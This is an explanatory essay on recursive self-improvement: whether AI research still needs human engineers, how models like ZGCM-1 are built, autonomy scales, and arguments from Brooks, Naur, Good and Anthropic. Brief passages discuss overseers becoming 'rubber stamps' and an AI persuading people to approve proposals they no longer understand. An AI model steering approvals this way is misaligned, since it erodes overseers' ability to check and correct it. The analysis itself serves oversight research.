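# Whether AI development depends on human engineers, and whether language models can build new AI systems without human direction

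## What it takes to build a language model or an agent

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that make them also use them to write software, including much of the software that goes into the next model. Some observers see this as the start of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Others, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, see only new tools in a workflow that people still direct.

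Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems design and build more capable successors, and the successors do the same. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reprints the passage alongside later versions of the idea.

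The word "self" is slightly misleading here. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that no single program has to rewrite its own code. The loop can include agents, people, automated tests and computers, so long as the gains from one round help produce the next. A company where people and AI systems build models side by side may therefore already have part of such a loop. People disagree about how much of the work still needs a person, which is hard to discuss without knowing what the work involves.

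### Models and agents

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely next time. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text. Further training adapts it to answer questions, write code and compose requests to software tools.

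A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, which is software that carries out the model's tool requests, returns the results and lets the model work through many steps towards a goal.

ZGCM-1, a model from two Chinese research institutes, is a useful case, though at 7.39 billion parameters it is far smaller than the leading commercial models. The ZGCM Team published the data recipes, code and training logs, and nine core contributors rated how much of the work AI agents could do without them (*ZGCM-1*, 2026).

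One of the team's tests shows what an agent is. The model gets a description of what a function does and has to find that function in a compiled program, where the original names are gone. It can ask Ghidra, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, to list functions, search for error messages or translate machine code into readable code. The scaffold runs each request and returns the output. When the model gives its answer, a checking program compares it with a hidden key. ZGCM-1 found the right function in 31 of 50 tasks, while Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size in the same scaffold, found 6, so the model matters a great deal. People still had to decide which Ghidra commands it could use, which programs to test it on, and that only an exact match would count. Building an agent consists largely of making decisions like these, and of deciding what the agent may access, what it should remember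 and when it has to stop.

### From raw text to a released model

Building a language model starts with data. Engineers collect web pages, scientific papers, code and mathematics, then write programs that extract the text and remove junk and duplicates. Someone also has to decide how much of each kind of data to include. The ZGCM team tested different mixtures on a small model with 0.3 billion parameters, then chose one of about 4.2 trillion tokens for the main training run.

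Some of these choices amount to deciding what the model is for. In one trial, the team sorted general text from simple to complex vocabulary and mixed in code and mathematics separately. They measured the effect in bits per byte, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The score fell from 1.99 to 0.81 on code and from 0.97 to 0.94 on mathematics, but got worse by 0.03 to 0.09 on general benchmarks. The team treats the code result as a sign of direction only, since the comparison was not well matched. They accepted the worse general scores because they wanted a model that was good at technical work, but a team that wanted a pleasant conversationalist could have chosen differently.

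Architecture is the network's internal layout. The main decision here was about attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Full attention covers all the earlier text, which takes much more computation when the text is long, while a sliding window covers only the most recent tokens, 128 in the final model. The team trained six designs on 10 billion tokens each. A layout with five window layers for every full layer ran fastest and matched full attention's final error of 1.93. A 3:1 layout reached 1.92 but ran slightly slower, so the team chose the 5:1 layout. This kind of comparison is easy to automate, but choosing which designs to compare is a different skill, and the experiment could rank only the six that somebody had chosen.

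Then comes the training code. ZGCM-1 ran on an NVIDIA library, so the engineers were mostly choosing and adapting parts: the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), the precision of the arithmetic, the way to split the work over many processors. Eight-bit numbers make training faster, but a few extreme values inside the network can wreck the whole run, so the team added a penalty that keeps such values small. They estimate that their design choices together reach a given error about four times faster than a standard setup:

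$$1.4 \times 1.5 \times 1.8 \times 1.1 \approx 4.2$$

The four factors are the gains from the attention layout, the eight-bit arithmetic, the optimizer and the placement of a normalisation step. The total is rough because the last factor is based on exploratory runs and because multiplying all four assumes that the gains do not overlap.

All of this needs a computing cluster, which engineers have to keep busy. Jobs crash, storage turns out to be too slow, or a job runs out of memory with settings that worked the day before. Engineers read the logs, find the fault and restart the job. Agents did a good deal of this work for ZGCM-1. They submitted jobs, diagnosed failures and changed settings. In one case, they studied how data moved through the storage system and adjusted the training code to suit it, which sped up training substantially.

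Pretraining is the long training run in which the model learns to predict text. People do most of the thinking before it starts. During the run, they mainly watch the error curve and decide whether to restart after an unusual bump. After pretraining, the ZGCM team added a middle stage of about 600 billion tokens, with more reasoning and tool use in the data and texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

Post-training turns the result into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers and successful agent sessions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each problem many times, a scorer marks the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. One ZGCM setting used 24 problems with 16 attempts each, or 384 attempts per step. People pick the examples and decide what earns a reward, and those decisions have side effects. The team found that heavy training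 on reasoning can make a model wordy and a bit worse at following exact instructions. On a standard test of instruction following, ZGCM-1 scored 75.4%, against 87.4% for Qwen3-8B.

Evaluation continues throughout development. The team built a set of 2,503 small tests covering 183 skills, which runs in two or three minutes, so they could quickly see what a change had helped or broken. Language models proposed skills and drafted tests and scorers, while researchers defined the boundaries between skills, audited the drafts and approved what was included.

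Releasing a model requires decisions that no test can settle, such as whether the model is good enough and safe enough, who gets access, and whether outsiders may have the parameters. The work after release includes serving the model to users, monitoring it for faults, patching the scaffold when an outside tool changes, and eventually retiring the system.

### Three claims about dependence

The claim that AI depends on engineers can be about how AI has been built, how it operates now, or what is possible in principle. People often use an argument for one of these claims as if it supported another.

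The claim is plainly true of the past. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company wrote code and documents themselves from 2021 to 2023, then began pasting in snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. But we can infer very little from this about the future. People wrote the first compilers (the programs that translate code for a machine) by hand, for example, and compilers now routinely compile their own next versions.

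The operational claim is that AI tools currently need people in order to work. It can hold for one task and fail for the next, and a new model can make it false within months. A July article in Der Spiegel (2026) gives a version of it. The magazine quotes Yang, who points out that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI judges its own results poorly. It also reports that Anthropic's developers have AI write more than 80% of the code and must still check it line by line. One can test the claim by taking the people away and seeing what breaks.

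Today's failures, however many there are, cannot establish that AI will *always* need engineers. That claim needs a reason why a future system could not do the job. Progress at particular tasks doesn't refute the claim either, because the task that needs a person might be one that nobody has automated yet.

AI could replace the engineers who build it and still depend on a person to direct the work. Someone who says "make it better at chemistry" and pays for the computers is directing the work, but doesn't need to know how to program.

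### What an "autonomous" system may still lack

"Without human direction" can mean that people have stopped supplying the method, the next step, the measure of success, the goal or the resources. For example, people gave ZGCM-1's data-cleaning agent a list of quality requirements, and the agent chose its own method and next steps. It wrote filtering scripts, ran them, inspected the resulting text and revised its rules until the text met the requirements. The last three rows below are hypothetical extensions of this example.

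| What the agent decides | What that would look like in data cleaning |
|---|---|
| Method | It writes its own filters to meet requirements that people set |
| Next step | It looks at the output and chooses whether to tighten a rule, try another or stop |
| Measure of success | It draws up the quality requirements itself |
| Goal | It decides what the model should be good at, or that data is not the problem to work on |
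| Resources | It obtains the storage and processors that it wants |

A company could call any of these agents autonomous in a press release. They also can't be ranked from least to most autonomous. For example, a simple script that rents extra machines whenever a queue gets long controls resources, within a budget, but makes no other important decisions.

It is harder to say whether an AI works without human direction when people still approve its proposals. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports a discussion in a working group at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, where participants found that they meant different things by self-improvement. One question was whether it counts if the AI does all the work but people keep supplying hardware or approving its proposals. Participants worried that people might stop understanding the proposals but keep approving them because the AI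 argues that they are safe. They compared this to a judge deciding on bail, who might never overrule an opaque system that has labelled the defendant "high-risk". A person formally directs such a process, but that direction is meaningful only to the extent that the person can refuse a proposal for a good reason.

Autonomy is not the same as skill. A data-cleaning agent that never consults anyone might still produce bad data. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability. A high score on a hard task is evidence that the agent can do the task, but not of who chose the task or wrote the scorer.

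### Published scales

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere (35 of them, by the count in TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale che crea i successori*) posted *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that had not been peer reviewed. It sets out five levels of recursive self-improvement, which CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* summarises. At the lowest level, an AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the next, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. Higher up, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after release. At the top level, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves.

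An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot correcting one of its answers does not qualify. The researchers expect software engineering to move up the scale more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, but give no timetable.

This scale mostly tracks method and how deep into the improvement process the AI's choices reach. It is much less informative about goals and resources. A system could reach the top level, refining the methods of AI research, while people set its goals and paid for all its processors. The lower levels need not involve building a new model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, places its own system on the first three levels of what appears to be the same scale. It uses "self-improvement" in a sense that other work applies to loops where the model stays frozen and only the material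 around it improves.

Other scales more closely measure how much direction people give. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments, while people specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries. At level 4, the system also forms its own subsidiary questions, while people still set the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review.

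The ZGCM team drew up a five-level scale of this kind and applied it to their own project. At level 2, an AI executes procedures that people specified. At level 4, it plans, executes and revises on its own within objectives that people defined. At level 5, it also identifies the research objectives. Nine core contributors rated 11 kinds of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each. They placed running experiments and deployment engineering at level 4, the design of architectures and learning algorithms at level 2, and everything else at level 3. No individual rating for design was above 3, and one of the 99 ratings was a 5. These ratings are insiders' opinions about one small model, so they are weak evidence about what a leading laboratory can do. Still, running experiments was rated two levels above designing architectures and learning algorithms, a difference that a single grade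 for the whole project would have hidden.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence across the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a report for RAND, an American policy research institute. They proposed a taxonomy of the activities that bear on recursive self-improvement and found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research. They also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so people still supply the goal, in the terms of the table above.

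That finding covers only what has been disclosed. The laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, or how much of their models' gains come from AI-generated ideas, so a system that did more could exist without outsiders knowing. Sarma and colleagues published in October 2026, and on the 30th of that month Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* still described models that direct their own training and development as something for the future.

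## The case that AI will go on needing engineers

People who expect AI to go on needing engineers hold one of two positions. Some think engineers have to take part throughout, because only they can understand the code, repair it and decide how to extend it. Others make the weaker claim that AI can take over the work of carrying out projects, while people set the goals and judge the results. If people who can't program could run an AI laboratory, the first claim would be false, but the second could still be true.

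An Anthropic research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one fits the weaker claim quite well. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, two researchers made modest progress in about a week, and AI agents then came close to solving the problem in over 800 hours of combined work. But people had set the problem. Yang, the researcher whom Der Spiegel quotes, is more concerned about how results are judged. He says that if an AI can't evaluate what it has built, its improvement loop may stop after one round.

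### The argument from origins

Engineers made AI, so AI needs engineers. This is more a common intuition than a worked-out position, and compilers show why it fails.

A compiler turns the source code that people write into machine code. Anyone who invents a programming language has to write its first compiler in another language, because nothing can translate the new one yet. The developers of Rust, for example, used an older language, OCaml. They then wrote a second compiler in Rust and used the first to translate it. The second compiler could translate its own source code, so they no longer needed the OCaml one. Each version of the Rust compiler now translates the next. Programmers call such a compiler self-hosting.

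The fact that engineers built AI doesn't prove that it will always need them. Rust's first compiler was written in OCaml, but Rust no longer depends on OCaml.

But consider what happens if a self-hosting compiler keeps translating itself and nobody edits the source. Let $S$ be the source code of a new version, $c_0$ the old compiler, and $c(S)$ the program that a compiler $c$ produces from $S$:

$$c_1 = c_0(S), \qquad c_2 = c_1(S), \qquad c_3 = c_2(S)$$

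The program $c_1$ follows the new version's rules, but the old compiler generated its machine code, so it may run slowly. Using the new rules, $c_1$ generates the machine code of $c_2$, which may run faster. Since $c_1$ and $c_2$ follow the same rules, they turn $S$ into the same program, and $c_3$ is identical to $c_2$. Recompiling $S$ therefore improves the compiler at most once, and further improvement requires somebody to write a better $S$.

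People decide that Rust needs a new feature, or that an error message confuses beginners, and they change the compiler's source code. So the compiler is a counterexample to the argument from origins, but it doesn't support the idea that AI can build its successors alone.

Unlike a compiler, a language model can edit $S$. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had a coding agent rework the training code of a small language model for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and Karpathy said the same changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Karpathy still chose the model and the task for the agent.

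### Deciding what to build

If Frederick Brooks is right, the work that compilers leave to people is also the hard part. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as awkward languages and slow machines. The essential difficulty, which Brooks thought was the hard part, is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". This means working out in detail what the program should do, including how it should deal with every other system it touches.

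Clients can't just tell the programmer what to build, because they don't know what they want in nearly the detail that a program requires. Even "make it work like our old paper system" is too simple, according to Brooks, since nobody wants exactly that. Mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may still be wrong.

Brooks drew a limit on productivity from this. If a share $a$ of all the effort goes into accidental difficulties, then a tool that removes them completely gives

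$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

If half the effort is accidental, removing it only doubles output. A tenfold gain requires nine-tenths of the effort to be accidental, and Brooks doubted the share was anywhere near that high. He considered AI specifically and expected little from it for the same reason.

The same argument applies to building models. Someone has to decide whether "better at chemistry" means better at exam questions or at planning laboratory work, and how much worse the model may get at conversation in exchange. An automated search needs those decisions expressed as a scorer. Alex Iacob, a PhD student quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), says that the test becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". Once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish, its improvement slows or stops. His team is trying to raise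 this limit by letting the test change, though someone presumably still has to decide what a changing test should reward.

Much of the reply comes from Brooks himself, who thought clients find out what they want by trying early versions and so recommended building prototypes quickly. A prototype used to take a programmer a good deal of work. A coding agent can now produce several in an afternoon, and the client can choose among them without knowing how to program. The client is still needed but no longer depends on an engineer to interpret their wishes.

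He also noticed that people become less particular when the alternative is cheap. The buyer of a two-million-dollar computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, the buyer of a $50,000 machine changed the payroll procedure to suit a packaged program. People might similarly accept an AI's guess about what they want.

Brooks allowed for exceptions such as sorting. Programs that generate other programs worked well there because a few parameters describe the problem, many methods are known, and there are explicit rules for choosing between them. Parts of model training look rather like sorting. When the ZGCM team compared attention layouts, it had a short list of designs and could score them on prediction error and speed. The specification argument is weak for this kind of work and much stronger for deciding what the model is for.

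So the argument more strongly supports the claim that people must set goals than the claim that they must be engineers. It would count against the need for engineers if people with no technical training routinely used agents to build complex, lasting software. To show that people aren't needed at all, a system would have to choose the goals for a new model without a brief, and users would have to prefer that model to one a human team had planned.

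### What the code leaves out

A different argument is that engineers have knowledge of a program that no file contains. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made it in a lecture later published as *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He considered the programmers' "theory" the main product of programming and the program's text a by-product. By "theory" he meant their understanding of how the program relates to the part of the world it serves, why each part of the program is the way it is, and how best to change it. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

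One of Naur's cases involves a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B had the annotated code, the full documentation and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases its members proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Group A spotted these at once and showed how to get the same result using facilities the compiler already had, which its documentation discussed at length. Later, other programmers took over without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

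Naur concluded that the theory is "inextricably bound to human beings". In his terms, a program dies when its team dissolves, even if computers go on running it, and reviving the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, applies this to language models, arguing that they have no theory and so can't replace programmers. He admits that he is arguing from authority.

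Sean Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, thinks Naur overstates the point, at least for large programs, but agrees that recovering a theory from code is difficult. AI agents have to recover one every time they start up, and he calls it a minor miracle that they work as well as they do. He expects the next big advance to be a way for agents to keep a theory long term, perhaps by changing their own weights (the model's parameters). CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) sides with Naur, and rejects both Goedecke's view that a lost theory can be recovered and his suggestion that programmers must sometimes do without one. Both think understanding matters, but they disagree about whether someone who comes to a program late can get it from the code.

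Naur's reason for tying the theory to human beings is less convincing now than his cases are. A good programmer sees that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could write down the criteria for such a resemblance, any more than for the likeness between two faces or two tunes. In 1985 that seemed to mean a computer couldn't recognise such resemblances. But neural networks now recognise faces without anyone having written down the criteria. Naur may well be right that documents can't hold the understanding, but it doesn't follow that only a person can.

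His own advice also offers a way around this difficulty. He recommended that a team without the theory discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. Rewriting everything is much harder for people than for an agent that can write a replacement overnight.

One could repeat Naur's case with an agent in place of group B. A few good patches would prove little, since his compiler took years to decay. But if agents kept extending a large program for years, with no human who understood it, and the design stayed simple, it would be hard to argue that only a human can hold the theory of a program.

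### Who answers for failures

Naur wanted programmers to have a professional status like that of engineers and lawyers, with responsibility for what the computer does. Applied to AI, this view implies that a person must answer for it when a model leaks medical records or an agent deletes a customer's files, because a court can't usefully fine a model and an employer can't shame one into being more careful.

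This is a formality unless the responsible person knows what is going on. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check in time what agents have done. He proposes measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how severe it could be. This seems a better measure than the number of approvals, since approvals don't prevent harm if agents can do serious damage in an hour and engineers typically take a day to notice.

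The argument requires a responsible person, but that person needn't be an engineer. An airline's directors answer for its safety, although most of them couldn't repair an engine. They rely on people who can, but the question here is whether AI could eventually do that work too.

Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, compares programming with chess. At first people were better than computers, then for a short time a person and a computer together were strongest, and eventually computers became too good for people to compete. Programming might not follow the same course, since chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. If programming does follow the same course, the law could require a person to approve work that the person can only make worse.

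Accountability could therefore keep people involved long after AI stopped needing their skills. This argument would be much weaker if customers, insurers and courts began to accept AI-built systems for which only a company, and no named engineer, was responsible.

### What language models may lack

Some sceptics think the obstacle lies in language models themselves. The best known is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers large language models a dead end. He is trying to build "world models", which predict what will happen in the physical world when a system acts.

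In Seoul in October he pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, while any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his talk in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). At the end of November, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he went further and said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He supports this with a calculation. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some two megabytes per second passing through the optic nerve:

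$$30 \times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} \approx 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \text{ megabytes per second} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

So a small child has seen about as much data as the largest models have read. This comparison counts raw data but doesn't show how much of it intelligence requires. People born blind never receive those 115 terabytes of visual data and can still become excellent scientists, though touch and hearing give them contact with the physical world that a text-only model lacks. Leading models, however, now train on images as well as text.

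LeCun has also offered experimental evidence. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne...*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October. They claim to show that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it is a reason to doubt that making language models larger is the best way to teach them about the world, but it is much less clear that it has any bearing on AI research.

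The best reply draws on LeCun's concession in Seoul that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where the next step is comparatively predictable. Building a language model is largely programming, mathematics and reading logs. A system that can't drive a car might therefore still train its successor, which might be one of LeCun's world models.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a paper mentioned by IT之家 that language models can't replace human genius because they lack its creative leap. He thinks AI needs to run simulations with a body in a virtual environment to gain some physical intuition before it derives a formula or writes code. But much of the progress in AI comes from modest changes, such as the 20 that Karpathy's agent found. Enough of these may add up to a better successor, or they may run out before then and somebody will have to come up with a new idea.

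Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for many years that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Coding agents partly address this objection, since the scaffold lets a model run compilers, test suites and other conventional software.

Sceptics used to cite Karpathy, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that human-level AI was about a decade away, partly because models don't go on learning after training as a new employee does. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined the company in May 2026 to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He could take that job without changing his forecast, because a model that retains nothing between sessions can still speed up the work of the people using it.

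These claims about missing abilities are easier to refute than most arguments in this debate. The claim that language models can't do the creative part of research would be hard to defend if a model came up with a new training method, leading laboratories adopted it, and the researchers involved agreed that the central idea was the model's. Current tests of research judgement provide much weaker evidence than that.

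### Better hardware and real-world testing

In October 2026 the computer scientist Peter Bentley objected in Live Science that an AI can't improve itself without better hardware and real-world testing. He was responding to *The Last AI Built by Humans*, whose proposals rest partly on the hope that self-improvement will lower the rising cost of computation.

Some improvement is clearly possible on existing hardware, since Karpathy's agent made training faster by changing code. Bentley may still be right about how far such gains could go before chips and energy became the limit. But needing hardware is different from needing AI engineers. A system that required new processors every year would depend on chip designers, factory workers and electricians, even if nobody wrote AI software for a living any more.

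Real-world testing matters because a scorer on a computer can only check what its designers thought to include. A model may plan a chemical synthesis that scores well on a benchmark but fails in the lab. Real-world testing doesn't necessarily require a person at every trial. Researchers at Nvidia have built ENPIRE, software that takes physical robots through the same loop of experiments that coding agents run on computers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, calls it a crude self-improvement loop, so it is early evidence at best. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject.

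Using robots slows the self-improvement loop. An agent can test a change to a small program in seconds and run a thousand copies of the test at once, while a robot has to pick up the object, drop it and try again. Bentley's objection is therefore more convincing about the speed of self-improvement than about its need for people. Both parts of the objection would look wrong if an AI produced several generations of successors on the same processors and tested them only in simulation, and outside users then found each generation better than the last at practical work.

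## The case that AI can come to build AI without people

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that such a machine could design even cleverer ones, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

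The step from the definition to better designs is hard to fault, because the definition covers everything a designer has to be good at. The other premises are more doubtful. Someone has to build the first such machine, each machine has to improve on the last by enough for the process to continue, and a good design has to be most of what a better machine requires, which leaves out the hardware and testing that Bentley had in mind. Good was describing what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed, so his argument doesn't show whether language models will ever become one.

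Good was wrong about the date. According to Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, he thought that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument is about what would follow if the machine were built, so the wrong date doesn't refute it. He also thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, but the developers of language models have got a long way by trial and error.

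Good didn't assume that people would give up control. His sentence about the "last invention", as quoted in a book on Bookmate, includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. People would then still be in charge, but they would rely on the machine's advice to stay in charge.

### The argument today

AI doesn't have to be better than people at everything in order to build AI. It only has to be good enough at AI research. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, made this case in May 2026, and Anthropic made it again a month later in *When AI builds itself*. Clark co-wrote the second piece, so the two shouldn't count as independent support. Put together, their reasoning is roughly this:

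1. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers.
2. Most of that work is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again.
3. Models already do much of the incremental work.
4. The skills that models still lack will improve through the same kind of training that gave them the others.
5. So at some point, no step in building a better model will need a person.

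Clark relies on the trend across public benchmarks, all of which he admits have flaws. One is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can install the code behind a published paper, run it and answer questions about the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Clark also observes that researchers spend much of their day on tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that models can now handle tasks of that length. He concludes that AI can automate a vast share of AI *engineering*, perhaps all of it, but says it isn't yet clear how much of AI *research* it can automate. Even so, he thinks it more likely than not that AI research will run without people by the end of 2028.

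The first premise is close to true, but computers are scarce. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the company's computing power today depends on decisions he made in 2024. A system that could think of a thousand experiments in an hour would still have to wait for processors to run them on. Like Bentley's objection, this scarcity has more to do with how fast AI could build AI than with whether it would need people.

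### Small steps and large ideas

Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and leans towards Lego. He doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he suspects it may not have to. His examples of such ideas are the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token. Anthropic says such ideas arrive years apart. In between, progress depends mostly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly it gets the results.

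This is a plausible account of how researchers spend their time, but the rarity of an idea is a poor guide to how much depends on it. All the incremental work on Transformers depends on somebody having thought of the Transformer. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, told Big Technology that a laboratory needs to push known techniques to their limit while also looking for the next innovation, which might bring a tenfold leap.

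"Years apart" also describes a field in which people do the incremental work. Suppose, for illustration, that a new architecture gives researchers eight years of small improvements. If AI makes the same improvements ten times faster, they run out in less than ten months, and further progress then depends on the next large idea. An inability to produce large ideas would therefore hold AI back sooner as it gets better at small improvements.

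It could still build several generations of successors before that happened. Clark claims only that even uncreative systems can probably improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones.

### How far "most of the work" goes

Anthropic describes setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. Say it is 5%, and that AI does the other 95% instantly while people take as long as before over their part. The formula that Brooks applied to programming tools then gives

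$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{0.05} = 20$$

According to Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. A twentyfold speed-up would be enormous, but the laboratory would still produce nothing if nobody did the remaining 5% of the work, so this calculation doesn't help establish step 5.

Twenty is probably too high as well, because the human part of the work can grow. The more code AI writes, the more code people have to check. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck there, and that employees working with AI produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

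Google DeepMind's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model gives a sense of how much human work can remain. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code. But people handed only 11.9% of code submissions over to an agent completely in September, up from 7.5% in April. They still have to correct about 88% of changes. They also choose research directions, design experiments and diagnose training problems. The report, which draws on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, found no meaningful end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

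So step 3 can be true, and become more so every month, while some human work remains. Whether the rest of that work goes away depends on step 4.

### Whether research judgement is one more skill

Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. Its examples are explaining why a joke is funny and working out what someone else believes, both of which models once failed at. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that an ability must be special because AI lacks it today.

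Research judgement is harder to check than code, which matters for training. A program can often check code in seconds. Clark concedes that this makes one of his examples unusually easy to automate, namely the design of kernels, the low-level code that runs operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Finding out whether a research direction works may take months and a great deal of computing power, and nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have produced. The ZGCM team's reinforcement learning could use hundreds of scored attempts in a single step, and no laboratory has nearly that many scored attempts at choosing a research programme.

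But many of the judgements researchers make are small. A researcher decides whether an odd result is a bug, or which of three runs to stop, and may learn by the next morning whether that was right. Laboratories have records of many such decisions, and a model could learn from them. Anthropic regards its own tests on these decisions as an early sign that models are improving. Models will therefore probably acquire some parts of research judgement well before others. Choosing the next experiment is probably easier to train than recognising that a whole approach will not work.

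Success in mathematics is weaker evidence than it seems that AI can build AI without people. Clark cites a team that had a Gemini model attempt about 700 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the team considered mildly interesting to other mathematicians. Clark acknowledges that mathematics and computer science may be unusually suited to AI. Later systems may do far better at such problems, but proofs can be checked, and people had already decided that these problems were worth solving.

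### Whether the trends will last

Step 4 also assumes that models keep improving. Clark relies most on the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He puts it at roughly 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase in about four years.

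Anthropic accepts that such curves may turn out to be S-curves, which start out looking exponential and then flatten. The simplest is the logistic curve, where $H$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the growth rate and $t_0$ is the time at which the curve is halfway up:

$$h(t) = \frac{H}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}} \approx H e^{k(t-t_0)} \quad \text{when } t \text{ is well before } t_0$$

The expression on the right is an ordinary exponential, so early data fit both curves about equally well, and we can learn very little from them about where the ceiling is. Anthropic reports that none of the capabilities it can measure has started to level off. This is some evidence against a nearby ceiling, but we'd see the same thing if the ceiling were two years away.

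The measurements also become less informative for the most capable models, where they would be most useful. Scores on a benchmark with a maximum have to level off near the top, even if models keep improving. Time horizons have no maximum, but METR, the research organisation that measures them, estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. If the trend sped up or slowed down above that level, outsiders might not notice for a while.

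But the trend doesn't have to continue forever for task length to stop being an obstacle. If the longest indivisible piece of work in AI research takes a month, models only have to complete month-long tasks reliably.

### Three futures

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, either because judgement doesn't come from more data and computing power or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, Anthropic expects major changes just from people putting today's models to many more uses. It considers this future unlikely and includes it for completeness.

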